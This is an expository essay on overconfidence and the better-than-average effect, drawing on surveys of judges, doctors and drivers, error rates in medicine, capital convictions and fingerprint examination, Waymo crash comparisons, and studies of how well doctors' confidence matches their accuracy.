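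The Nebraska teachers are the clearest remaining case. If they all judged by the same standard and each was at least 50% sure, too many placed themselves in the top quarter for their beliefs to be right on average. But they may have used different standards. A lecturer who explains things clearly may think clarity matters most in teaching, while a colleague who inspires students may think inspiration matters more. Both can then be right that they are better than most by their own definition. Drivers may also use different standards, since one may value caution and another quick reactions. Reversal rates leave less room for this, which is one reason they were a good thing to ask judges about.

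All of these tests also assume that people claim a position only when they are at least 50% sure of it. Someone choosing between four quarters may simply pick the likeliest, even if she gives it only a 40% chance. More generally, the limit is *q*/*c* of the group, where *c* is how sure the people making the claim are on average. The magistrate judges' 56.1% would be reasonable if those claiming the lowest quarter were, on average, no more than 45% sure.

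### Making people bet on their rank

Benoît and Dubra's argument shows that most surveys cannot prove overconfidence, but people may still be overconfident. To find out, researchers have to learn how sure people are of their rank. Benoît, Dubra and Don Moore did this in *Does the Better-than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (2014) by giving people quizzes and letting them choose between a prize that depended on how they ranked and a lottery with known odds.

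A person's choice between the lottery and a bet on herself shows how confident she is. Suppose the lottery gives a 60% chance of winning, and the bet wins if she finishes in the top half. If she wants to win, she should bet on herself only if she is at least 60% sure of finishing in the top half. By the general version of the limit, at most 50/60 of the group, or 83%, can reasonably bet on themselves. If 95% do, their beliefs are too high on average.

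The usual surveys do not prove that people overestimate their rank, but two experiments that Benoît, Dubra and Moore designed to meet this objection found that people did. On the easy quizzes, more people bet on themselves than a group of rational people who understood the quizzes would have. The researchers concluded only that some people are overconfident about their rank in some circumstances.

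According to *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, Owens and colleagues argued in 2014 that researchers who infer beliefs from choices probably overestimate overconfidence. People may like to bet on themselves even when they know that a lottery offers slightly better odds. If so, part of their apparent overconfidence is a preference for control rather than a mistake about rank.

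The difference between apparent and real overconfidence matters outside the laboratory. A judge who is 90% sure she is in the top half may refuse a second opinion, while one who thinks she has a 51% chance has little reason to, even if both give the same answer on a questionnaire.

### Tasks that people find hard

Vanity does not fully explain why people overrate themselves, because they do not rank themselves above average at everything they would like to be good at. In 1999 Justin Kruger asked students what percentage of their classmates they surpassed at eight activities. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman, 2022) reproduces his results.

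| Activity | Average percentile students gave themselves |
|---|---|
| Driving | 65.4 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 |
| Saving money | 61.5 |
| Using a computer mouse | 58.8 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 |
| Juggling | 26.5 |
| Programming a computer | 24.8 |

The average student's true percentile must be about 50, so the students underrated their chess by about as much as they overrated their driving, or somewhat more. Kruger argued that people start from how good they are at something and make too little allowance for how good everybody else is. On this account, people overrate themselves at things most people can do, such as riding a bicycle, and underrate themselves at things most people cannot do, such as juggling.

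Kruger checked how well students' ratings of their own skill and of their classmates' skill predicted where they ranked themselves. Someone who wants to know whether she drives better than her classmates should give equal and opposite weight to her own skill and theirs. For driving, the students' ratings of their own skill had a weight of 0.89, and their ratings of their classmates' skill only −0.25. For juggling, the weights were 0.89 and −0.16.

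Korbmacher and colleagues repeated Kruger's study with 756 American adults and found the same pattern. They also varied the difficulty of the activities, asking some participants to rate themselves at driving an automatic car in their own country and others at driving a manual car abroad, on the other side of the road. Participants tended to rank themselves above average on the easier versions and below average on the harder ones. This is stronger evidence that difficulty affects the rankings than Kruger's original comparison, because driving and juggling differ in many ways besides difficulty.

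These results agree with Moore and Healy's findings from easy and hard quizzes, and they suggest another explanation for the judges' answers. Deciding cases fairly is difficult, but it may not feel difficult to a judge who rarely discovers her mistakes. If she finds it easy to put race out of her mind, she may forget that her colleagues find it just as easy, and so rank herself above them without meaning to flatter herself.

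One way to test this would be to have judges rank themselves on tasks they know they find hard, such as checking the statistics in an expert's report. If they ranked themselves below their colleagues on those tasks, vanity would be a poor explanation for their high rankings elsewhere. The surveys of judges covered only core parts of the job, so they do not allow this comparison.

### Whether judges can avoid racial bias

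Some direct evidence also supports the judges. The main part of Rachlinski and colleagues' study tested 133 trial judges from several parts of the United States rather than asking them to rate themselves. These judges were a different group from the 36 who ranked themselves in New York.

The judges first decided some hypothetical cases. In one, a high school basketball player had injured a teammate and made a weak claim of self-defence. Some judges read that the defendant was black and the victim white, and the others read the reverse. Of the white judges, 73% would have convicted the black defendant and 80% the white one, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier study of the same case by Sommers and Ellsworth, 90% of white members of the public would have convicted the black defendant and 70% the white one.

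Half of the black judges would have convicted the black defendant, while 92% would have convicted the white one. The victim's race changed along with the defendant's, so the judges may have been responding to either.

After deciding the cases, the judges took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort faces and words when white faces share a key with good words and black faces with bad ones, and then the other way round. Of the 85 white judges, 87% were faster with the first arrangement, so their automatic associations were much like those of other white Americans. What the test measures is disputed. The white judges' scores did not predict their verdicts in the basketball case, and Rachlinski and colleagues think these judges noticed the risk of bias and corrected for it. In a show of hands, most of the judges said they had suspected the study was about race.

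The judges may do less well when nothing alerts them to race. In two other cases, about a shoplifter and an armed robber, the researchers did not mention race. They first flashed words on a screen, too briefly for most people to read. Half of the judges saw words associated with black Americans, and the rest saw unrelated words. Which words the judges saw made no difference to the sentences overall. But after seeing the words associated with black Americans, judges with a stronger automatic preference for white faces tended to be harsher, and judges with the opposite preference more lenient. These tendencies fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

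The white judges' results in the basketball case are only partly reassuring. Fewer than 50 of them read each version, so the result is compatible with a bias of about ten percentage points against the black defendant, no bias, or a larger bias in his favour. Bias could also be weaker or stronger in a real courtroom than in the experiment. The judge can usually see the defendant's race, which may put her on guard, but she may have dozens of other cases to get through and little time to question her first reaction.

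Even if the judges can set race aside, that suggests only that a judge may be good at avoiding bias. It doesn't support the claim they made in New York, because it gives a judge no reason to think she is better at it than her colleagues, who have the same training and passed the same test. If nearly all judges are good at avoiding bias, one in the bottom quarter may still be very good at it, and her mistake in ranking herself highly would be more about her colleagues' ability than her own.

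Rachlinski and colleagues were more worried that judges who are sure they are fair might not always make the deliberate effort needed to correct for bias. The researchers could not test this because the judges who ranked themselves were not the ones who decided the cases.

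## Counts of error in medicine, courts, forensic science and driving

The surveys of judges, doctors and drivers could not show which people overrated themselves, because the researchers did not know how often each person was right. To count errors, researchers compare many decisions with a reference standard, usually without asking the people who made them to rate their own ability.

Each count also needs a denominator, the number of cases in which an error could have occurred. The choice of denominator can change the error rate more than differences in skill can.

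| Decision | Error rate | Out of | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a dangerous disease | 11.1% missed or late | Americans with a serious infection, vascular event or cancer | Later clinical findings |
| Reading a screening mammogram | 13% of cancers missed | Women with breast cancer | Cancer diagnosis within a year |
| Convicting and sentencing to death | At least 4.1% innocent | US death sentences, 1973–2004 | Official exoneration |
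| Comparing fingerprints | 0.2% false matches | Pairs from different people | Known source of each print |
| Comparing fingerprints | 4.2% wrongly ruled out | Pairs from the same person | Known source of each print |
| Driving | 3.3 crashed vehicles | Million miles driven in the US | Police reports |

Doctors miss one dangerous disease in nine and fingerprint examiners wrongly rule out one match in 24, but these rates cannot be used to rank the professions by carelessness, because doctors' cases may be harder.

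### Missed diagnoses

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated that about 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after doctors misdiagnose a dangerous disease, and that about 371,000 of them die. They calculated this by multiplying the number of new cases of each disease by the share of patients who suffered serious harm after a wrong or late diagnosis.

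For stroke, the researchers started with 952,000 cases a year. Clinical studies suggested that doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 17.5% of cases, and that 9.8% of all stroke patients, or about 94,000 people, are both misdiagnosed and seriously harmed. The researchers did the same for 14 other diseases, then applied average error rates to the remaining infections, vascular events and cancers, which brought the total to 603,000. Earlier research had found that these three categories account for 75.8% of serious harm from misdiagnosis, so they divided 603,000 by 0.758 to get 795,000 for all diseases.

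Each step adds uncertainty. The researchers give a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000, and the estimate falls to 549,000 if they count only the main diagnosis for each hospital stay. For sepsis alone, the range is 23,000 to 165,000. The rates of harm depend heavily on five studies with a total of 1,216 diagnostic errors.

The total also includes people whom a correct diagnosis might not have saved. A patient who dies of a missed stroke counts as harmed even if prompt treatment would have failed. Newman-Toker and colleagues accept that nobody knows how many of these harms are preventable. Newman-Toker is a former president of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, which helped fund the study.

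The rates are more useful than the total for judging doctors. A patient with one of these diseases has about an 11% chance of a missed or late diagnosis and a 4% chance of serious harm from it. But Americans make more than a billion healthcare visits a year, most of them for something less dangerous, so the chance of serious harm per visit is below 0.1%. None of these figures counts false alarms, so a doctor who diagnosed a stroke in every patient would have a perfect record on strokes.

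### Reviews of hospital records

Other researchers look for errors in the records of individual patients. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), by David Bates and colleagues, examined 2,809 randomly chosen admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses searched the records for signs that care had injured the patient, and doctors then judged the possible cases. They found at least one such injury, called an adverse event, in 23.6% of admissions. They judged at least one of these injuries preventable in 6.8% of admissions, and at least one both preventable and serious in 1.0%.

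The 23.6% is therefore not an error rate. An adverse event can happen without a mistake, as when a patient reacts badly to a drug that nobody could have known she was allergic to. The rate also depends heavily on how adverse events are defined. According to Fierce Healthcare, a Harvard study published in 1991 found them in only 3.7% of admissions, but it used narrower criteria, so the difference between the two studies does not show that hospitals became six times as dangerous.

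Andrew Auerbach and colleagues looked for missed and late diagnoses in 2,428 patients who had died or gone to intensive care at 29 American hospitals. Two trained doctors reviewed each case, and they found a diagnostic error in 550 (23%), according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *New Research Identifies High Rates and Common Causes of Diagnostic Errors* (2024). Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024) reports that the errors harmed 436 patients. The reviewers thought an error had contributed to 121 of the 1,863 deaths, or about one in 15.

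The researchers warned against treating 23% as the error rate for hospital patients in general, because they had chosen patients who did badly, and misdiagnosis is one reason patients do badly. Studies of more typical patients find lower rates. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 52 of 347 patients in a Swiss study, 43 of whom suffered harm. HealthDay's *1 in 14 U.S. Hospital Patients Fall Victim to Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024) describes a study by Anuj Dalal and colleagues, who sampled 675 patients from more than 9,000 at a Boston hospital.

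| Patients | Any diagnostic error | Harmful diagnostic error |
|---|---|---|
| Died or went to intensive care, 29 US hospitals | 23% | 18% |
| Medical inpatients, Switzerland | 15% | 12% |
| General medical patients, one Boston hospital | – | about 7% |

In these studies, clinicians judge whether there was an error by reading the record afterwards. They often know how the case ended, which can make a missed diagnosis look more obvious than it was at the time. An autopsy gives a firmer answer, but *Agreement Between Clinical and Anatomopathological Diagnoses in Pediatric Intensive Care* notes that few institutions perform autopsies in even a quarter of hospital deaths, and many do so in only about 10% or fewer. As a result, few doctors find out whether they were right about a patient who died, much as the judge seldom learns whether race affected her rulings.

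### Reading scans

Radiologists appear to make fewer errors than other doctors. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* cites an estimated error rate of 2% to 5% for specialists who diagnose from images, compared with up to 15% in fields such as family and emergency medicine. The gap may partly reflect measuring errors as a share of all scans, including normal ones. If most scans are normal, a radiologist can miss many of the abnormal ones and still read nearly all scans correctly.

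Constance Lehman and colleagues (2017), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography*, compared nearly 1.7 million American mammograms with later breast cancer diagnoses. They counted a cancer as missed if the radiologist judged the scan normal and the woman was diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. In every 1,000 scans, the radiologists found about five cancers, missed about one, and called back about 110 women who turned out not to have cancer.

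Radiologists missed 13% of cancers, but they missed a cancer in only 0.08% of scans. They also raised a false alarm for 11% of the women without cancer. Calling back more women would catch more cancers but also frighten more healthy women. Some of the missed cancers may have been invisible on the scan or grown after it, so even a perfect reader might not have found them all.

### The dispute over deaths from medical error

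In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel claimed in *Medical error—the third leading cause of death in the US* that medical error kills about 251,000 Americans a year. They combined four earlier studies into a death rate of 0.71% of hospital admissions and multiplied it by the 35.4 million admissions in 2013. By their estimate, only heart disease and cancer killed more people. Other researchers still repeat the ranking, for example in the introduction to *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors*.

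The evidence for this large total was weak. Three of the four studies together reviewed fewer than 4,000 patients and found 35 deaths to which medical care had contributed. The fourth relied on billing records for Medicare patients, most of whom are elderly. Their death rate is a poor guide to the rate among all patients, who include women giving birth and young people with broken legs.

In *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (2017), Kaveh Shojania and Mary Dixon-Woods criticised the estimate. One of their objections was that error would have to account for roughly a third of all hospital deaths in the United States, which numbered about 715,000 in 2010. In *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020), Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues combined studies that had judged whether individual deaths were preventable. They estimated that 3.1% of hospital deaths were, or about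 22,000 a year in the United States.

A national total extrapolated from the Massachusetts study would depend on very few cases. Seven patients died after adverse events, and the reviewers thought one of those deaths was preventable. American hospitals have about 35.8 million stays a year, so one preventable death in 2,809 admissions would correspond to about 12,700 a year nationally. If the reviewers had judged all seven preventable, the total would have been about 89,000. Even if they judged every case correctly, chance variation makes a single observed death compatible with anything from about 300 to 71,000 deaths a year. Bates and colleagues did not make this calculation, and their study was not designed for it.

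It is also hard to judge whether a death was preventable. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer asked doctors to review 111 deaths at American veterans' hospitals for *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001). The reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable. But many of these patients were already close to death, and reviewers often disagreed. After allowing for both, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5% of the patients would have lived three months or more in good cognitive health if their care had been optimal.

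Extrapolation makes a total too high when researchers apply a rate from unusually sick patients to everybody, or when they count every death to which care contributed as one that better care would have prevented. In an extreme example, *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* applies diagnostic error rates of 5% to 20%, which come partly from autopsies, to 1.3 billion healthcare visits and estimates 65 to 260 million errors a year. Autopsied patients are very different from people who see a doctor about a minor illness.

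Newman-Toker and colleagues' figure of 371,000 deaths is higher than Makary and Daniel's. Newman-Toker's team notes that earlier estimates for all medical error ranged from 12,500 to 250,000, and argues that those studies overlooked many diagnostic errors. The team also counts deaths from errors in clinics and emergency departments, and attributes only about 105,000 of the 371,000 to inpatient care. The estimates therefore differ partly because the studies count different things. Even the low estimates imply that mistakes kill thousands of hospital patients each year, so medical error is a serious problem even though it is unclear how common it is.

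### Innocent people sentenced to death

In 2006, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that American criminal convictions have an error rate of 0.027%, a figure that is much too low because of a similar mistake. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) explains that the figure comes from dividing known exonerations by all felony convictions. Almost all the known exonerations were in murder and rape cases, but the convictions included those for drug possession, car theft and tax evasion.

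Most wrongful convictions never come to light. About 95% of American felony convictions follow a guilty plea, usually in a routine hearing where nobody presents evidence. Few of these defendants have a lawyer afterwards, and appeals rarely reconsider whether they were guilty. An innocent man who pleads guilty to burglary to avoid a longer sentence will probably never be exonerated. Because hardly anyone checks such cases, researchers cannot use the number of exonerations to estimate how many innocent people plead guilty.

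Gross and colleagues therefore studied death penalty cases, which people check most carefully. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences, but they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Nearly all prisoners on death row have lawyers, appeal courts review every case, and officials are especially anxious not to execute an innocent person. If most innocent prisoners on death row are eventually cleared, the exoneration rate there should be close to the rate of wrongful conviction.

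Between 1973 and 2004, American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death, and 117 of them, or 1.6%, were later exonerated through proceedings that began by the end of 2004. That figure understates the rate of wrongful convictions for two reasons. Some prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two by then, while exonerations took an average of about ten years. Many others had their sentences reduced to life in prison by a court or governor, after which lawyers and courts gave their cases much less attention. Gross and colleagues found that these prisoners were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those still facing execution.

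The researchers then estimated how many prisoners would have been cleared if all of them had remained under threat of execution. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study before it ends. At each point in time, the calculation includes only the people still at risk.

Suppose 1,000 people are sentenced to death. During the first ten years, ten are exonerated, and at the end of that time another 490 have their sentences reduced. During the next ten years, ten of the remaining 500 are exonerated. The simple rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. But a prisoner who stayed on death row throughout had a 1% chance of exoneration in the first decade and a 2% chance in the second, so the chance over both decades is:

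1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 3.0%

Gross and colleagues did the same kind of calculation with the real dates, counting only the 107 exonerations that began under threat of execution. They estimated that 4.1% of prisoners would be exonerated within 21.4 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

This method assumes that the prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, which is probably untrue. States may be less likely to execute prisoners whose guilt is in doubt, and courts may be more willing to reduce their sentences. To see how much this mattered, the researchers assumed that none of the executed prisoners would ever have been exonerated, and that those with reduced sentences would have been exonerated at twice the average rate. The estimate rose from 4.1% to 4.4%. It would have fallen below 4.1% only if the rate for prisoners with reduced sentences were less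 than 1.77 times the average.

It is also uncertain how well exoneration identifies innocent prisoners. Some exonerated prisoners may be guilty, and if 10% were, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. But some innocent prisoners are never cleared, and 216 prisoners had been on death row for more than 21.4 years without exoneration. Gross and colleagues think innocent prisoners who are never cleared outnumber guilty ones who are exonerated, so they call 4.1% conservative.

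As the researchers note, the figure does not apply to other crimes. Murder cases may produce more wrongful convictions than others, because the police and prosecutors feel pressure to solve them even when the evidence is weak. The figure also does not measure how often judges are wrong, because a wrongful death sentence usually involves the police, witnesses, lawyers and a jury as well as a judge. The study leaves out guilty people who go free, and nobody has a comparable way to count them.

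### Fingerprint comparisons

Forensic scientists can measure errors more directly because they can ask examiners to compare fingerprints collected from known people, so the researchers know the right answer before the examiner begins.

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Bradford Ulery, Austin Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. One print in each pair resembled the smudged or partial marks found at crime scenes, and the other was a clear print taken from a known finger. Examiners wrongly declared a match in six of the 4,083 comparisons (about 0.1%) where the prints came from different people and the examiner thought the mark was good enough to identify somebody. When the prints came from the same person, they wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons.

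Hicklin and colleagues published a newer study in 2025, *Accuracy and reproducibility of latent print decisions*. It used pairs found by searching a large fingerprint database, which can return prints from different people that look very similar. The 156 examiners gave these answers:

| Examiner's decision | Prints from the same person | Prints from different people |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 62.6% | 0.2% |
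| Not a match | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Mark not good enough to use | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Examiners were much more likely to miss a match than to declare a false one. This may be deliberate, since a false match can help convict an innocent person. The table also shows that the error rate depends on how researchers treat undecided cases. Examiners failed to identify more than a third of the matching pairs, mostly because they declined to decide.

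Examiners made many more false matches in another experiment, run by the Miami-Dade police and reviewed in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, 2016). In 995 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, they made 42 false matches, or about one in 24. Thirty-five of these may have been clerical errors, such as writing down the wrong finger, and leaving them out lowers the rate to about one in 137. A clerical error would matter just as much to a defendant if nobody caught it, but it is weak evidence of how well an examiner compares prints.

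Even with a low false-match rate, a large share of declared matches can be wrong if few of the compared pairs come from the same person. Suppose an examiner compares 1,000 pairs and declares true and false matches at the rates found in the 2025 study. If half the pairs come from the same person, she will declare about 313 true matches and one false one. If only ten pairs do, she will declare about six true matches and two false ones, so a quarter of her matches will be wrong.

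In real investigations, a second examiner often checks a match, which should catch some mistakes. But examiners in an experiment know they are taking a test and may be more careful than usual. They also don't see the details of a real case, such as a suspect's confession, which might influence the comparison.

### Crashes and the 94% claim

Serious crashes are easier to count than wrong diagnoses or wrongful convictions because they are hard to miss. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, or about one police-reported crash every 25 years for somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year. This rate doesn't measure how often drivers make mistakes, because many minor crashes are never reported to the police and a driver may not be to blame for a crash she is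 in.

The widely repeated claim that human error causes 94% of crashes comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*, a 2015 report by Santokh Singh for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and gave each one a "critical reason", which was often the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. In 94% of cases this was something a driver did or failed to do. Singh warns that the critical reason is not necessarily the cause of the crash and does not show who was at fault.

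If a driver hits a pedestrian at a crossing where the street light is broken, the critical reason may be the driver's failure to see him, even though fixing the light might have prevented the crash. The claim also does not mean that removing human drivers would prevent 94% of crashes, since a machine could fail in the same situations or cause other crashes. The survey looked only at crashes, so it cannot measure how often people drive well.

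### Human drivers and Waymo

The clearest comparison between people and a machine comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars drive on the same streets as human drivers, and researchers can count the same kinds of crash for both. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles through the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance. This figure is unrelated to the 94% in the 2015 report. Newer figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026.

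| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |

Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rates from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive. They counted only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common on crowded streets. They raised the human rate for crashes with any reported injury, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. They did not adjust the rates for crashes with serious injuries or crashes in which an airbag deployed, which probably makes the human drivers look slightly safer than they were.

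The benchmark counts every crashed vehicle, so if two human drivers hit each other, both count, just as a Waymo car counts when it hits somebody else. Counting the human collision only once would make people look about twice as safe as they are. The comparison also includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Waymo's advantage was smallest in rear-end crashes, perhaps because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind. These crashes caused injuries about half as often as the benchmark would predict.

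The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 85% and 99%, even if the benchmark is right. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, so the count of serious crashes could rise as more reports arrive. Its cars have not driven far enough for a comparison of deaths alone.

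Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and it collected the mileage data and compiled the comparison itself. But companies must report crashes to the federal government, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the method and also found significantly fewer serious crashes over 56.7 million miles. Quartz notes that critics still want more independent studies, and that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results provide little evidence about driving in snow or on country roads.

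Newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. In an insurance study by Swiss Re, working with Waymo, that covered 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel with nobody inside to hurt, but this probably explains little of the difference either, because airbags deploy even in empty cars and those crashes were less common by a similar amount.

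The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a sober and careful person is probably safer than the benchmark. No one can calculate how much safer, because official records don't include how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. But to match Waymo's record on serious crashes, that person would need to be about 19 times as safe as the average driver on the same streets. Even if Waymo's record is partly luck and its true reduction in serious crashes is only 85%, they would need to be nearly seven times as safe. Most people believe they are better than the median driver, but matching Waymo would take far more than that.

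### Error rates and individual practitioners

A profession's error rate does not show whether its members overrate themselves. A radiologist who misses 13% of cancers and thinks she misses 13% judges herself accurately. A better radiologist who misses 5% but thinks he misses 1% overrates himself.

Errors can also be very unevenly shared. In the 2011 fingerprint study, only five of the 169 examiners declared a false match, while 85% missed at least one true match. Each examiner compared only about 24 usable pairs from different people, so making no false matches in the test was weak evidence that an examiner would not make one in future.

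A high error rate may also mean that the cases are hard. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 1.5% of heart attacks but 62.1% of spinal abscesses, a rare infection near the spinal cord. Suppose two doctors perform at these rates. One sees 99 patients with heart attacks and one with a spinal abscess, and can expect to miss or delay about two diagnoses. The other sees 90 with heart attacks and ten with abscesses, and can expect to miss or delay between seven and eight. The second doctor's overall error rate is almost four times as high, even though both are equally good at diagnosing each condition.

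A driver's risk of crashing depends partly on where they drive. Waymo's benchmark rate of serious crashes for human drivers is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and Waymo's researchers attribute much of the variation between places to the streets. Someone who moved from Phoenix to San Francisco would probably become more likely to crash even if they drove just as well.

If the second doctor believes she is as good as the first, she is right, even though a simple count of her errors would make her seem overconfident. To find out whether she overrates her own judgement, researchers would need to ask how sure she was of each diagnosis, then check how often she was right.

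## Studies that check experts' confidence against results

Some researchers have recorded how sure experts were of their judgments and then checked whether those judgments were right. These studies avoid the main weakness of the surveys, because the experts don't have to guess how good their colleagues are.

### How researchers measure calibration

Researchers ask people how sure they are of each answer, group the answers by stated confidence, and count how many in each group are right. Suppose a radiologist gives a diagnosis and a confidence level for 200 scans:

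| Stated confidence | Scans | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 100% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

Her average confidence is 80%, but she is right about 140 of the 200 scans, or 70%, so she is overconfident by ten percentage points. All of that overconfidence comes from the scans she felt surer about. In *Diagnostic error, overconfidence and self-knowledge*, Cassam (2017) cites quiz research with a similar pattern, in which people who were 100% sure were right 80% of the time and people who were 90% sure were right 70% of the time.

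Confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. If the radiologist said 70% for every scan and was right on 70% of them, she would be perfectly calibrated, but her confidence would not help anyone decide which patients need a second opinion. The confidence she reports in the table does help, because she is right more often when she feels certain.

Researchers need many judgements from one person to show that the person is overconfident. Someone who is right 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure still has a 7% chance of getting three or more out of ten such judgements wrong. Most studies therefore pool the answers of many people, which shows how well calibrated the group is but not who in it is overconfident.

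### Doctors' confidence in easy and hard cases

Berner and Graber (2008), in *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine*, argued that doctors generally underestimate how likely their diagnoses are to be wrong. *Overconfident Docs Need Dose of Reality* (2008) quotes their remark that many clinicians accept that diagnostic errors happen but find it "inconceivable" that their own error rate is as high as the published one. This belief closely matches the holier-than-thou bias, although an individual doctor who holds it may be one of the better ones.

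*Bold and Wrong* describes a 2013 experiment in which Meyer and colleagues compared doctors' confidence with their accuracy. They gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The internists received each case in four stages, from the patient's history to the results of definitive tests. After each stage they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

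| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 out of 10 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 out of 10 |

From the easier cases to the harder ones, accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points, while confidence fell by less than one point out of ten. If a rating of 7.2 means 72% sure, the internists were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. They may not have meant their ratings that way, since nobody told them to treat the scale as a probability. More confident internists asked for fewer additional tests. The internists as a group asked for more reference material on the harder cases, so they had some sense that these were difficult.

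The researchers picked two of the cases because they were hard, which affects the result. Peter Juslin argued in 1993 that people are well calibrated on questions drawn at random from ordinary life, and that overconfidence on hard questions depends on how experimenters choose them. An internist seldom sees a run of patients whom 94% of her colleagues would misdiagnose, so over a normal month she may be only slightly overconfident. But patients with unusual diseases most need their doctor to notice that she is unsure.

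Doctors may be better at recognizing which of their cases they are likely to get wrong than at judging how good they are at diagnosis. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with trainee internists, differences in the trainees' average confidence accounted for only 3% of the differences in their average accuracy. Yet the trainees found cases more complex, and put more effort into them, when they got the diagnosis wrong. *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department* also cites several studies in which doctors' confidence in a particular case was associated with accuracy.

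### Certain diagnoses and autopsies

Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, studied 126 patients who died in a hospital's intensive care unit and were autopsied. They used the medical records to grade how certain each diagnosis had been, and three intensive care specialists compared the diagnoses with the autopsy findings. A conference abstract of the same study, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), gives the full results.

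| Certainty of the diagnosis | Autopsy fully confirmed it | New finding, treatment probably unaffected | New finding that would probably have changed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 31.0% | 8.7% |
| Minor doubt | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Major doubt | 34.2% | 55.3% | 10.5% |

Errors that probably affected treatment were almost as common among diagnoses made with certainty as among doubtful ones. But there were only 12 such errors, so chance could easily hide a real difference.

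In a study by Podbregar and colleagues, autopsies fully confirmed about 60% of the diagnoses that doctors were certain of and 37% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in 100 studies of this size, so the paper's conclusion that no level of certainty predicted what the autopsy would find seems too strong.

Autopsies did not fully confirm 40% of the diagnoses that doctors were certain of, but not all of those diagnoses were wrong. The specialists counted any active disease the doctor had missed as an error, so a doctor who correctly diagnosed a fatal heart attack could count as mistaken if the patient also had undiagnosed pneumonia. The study also left out everyone who survived, and the researchers inferred how certain the doctors were from the records instead of asking the doctors.

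Cameron and colleagues asked doctors about their confidence indirectly, through whether they would have requested an autopsy. Autopsies failed to confirm 15% of the main diagnoses when the doctors said they would have requested one, and 14% when they said they would not. The doctors' judgment of which deaths needed checking apparently did not help identify which diagnoses were wrong.

### Forecasts for dying patients

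*Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000) compared doctors' survival estimates with the dates their patients died. The researchers telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. The doctors had little reason to soften their estimates, because they gave them to the researchers and not to the patients.

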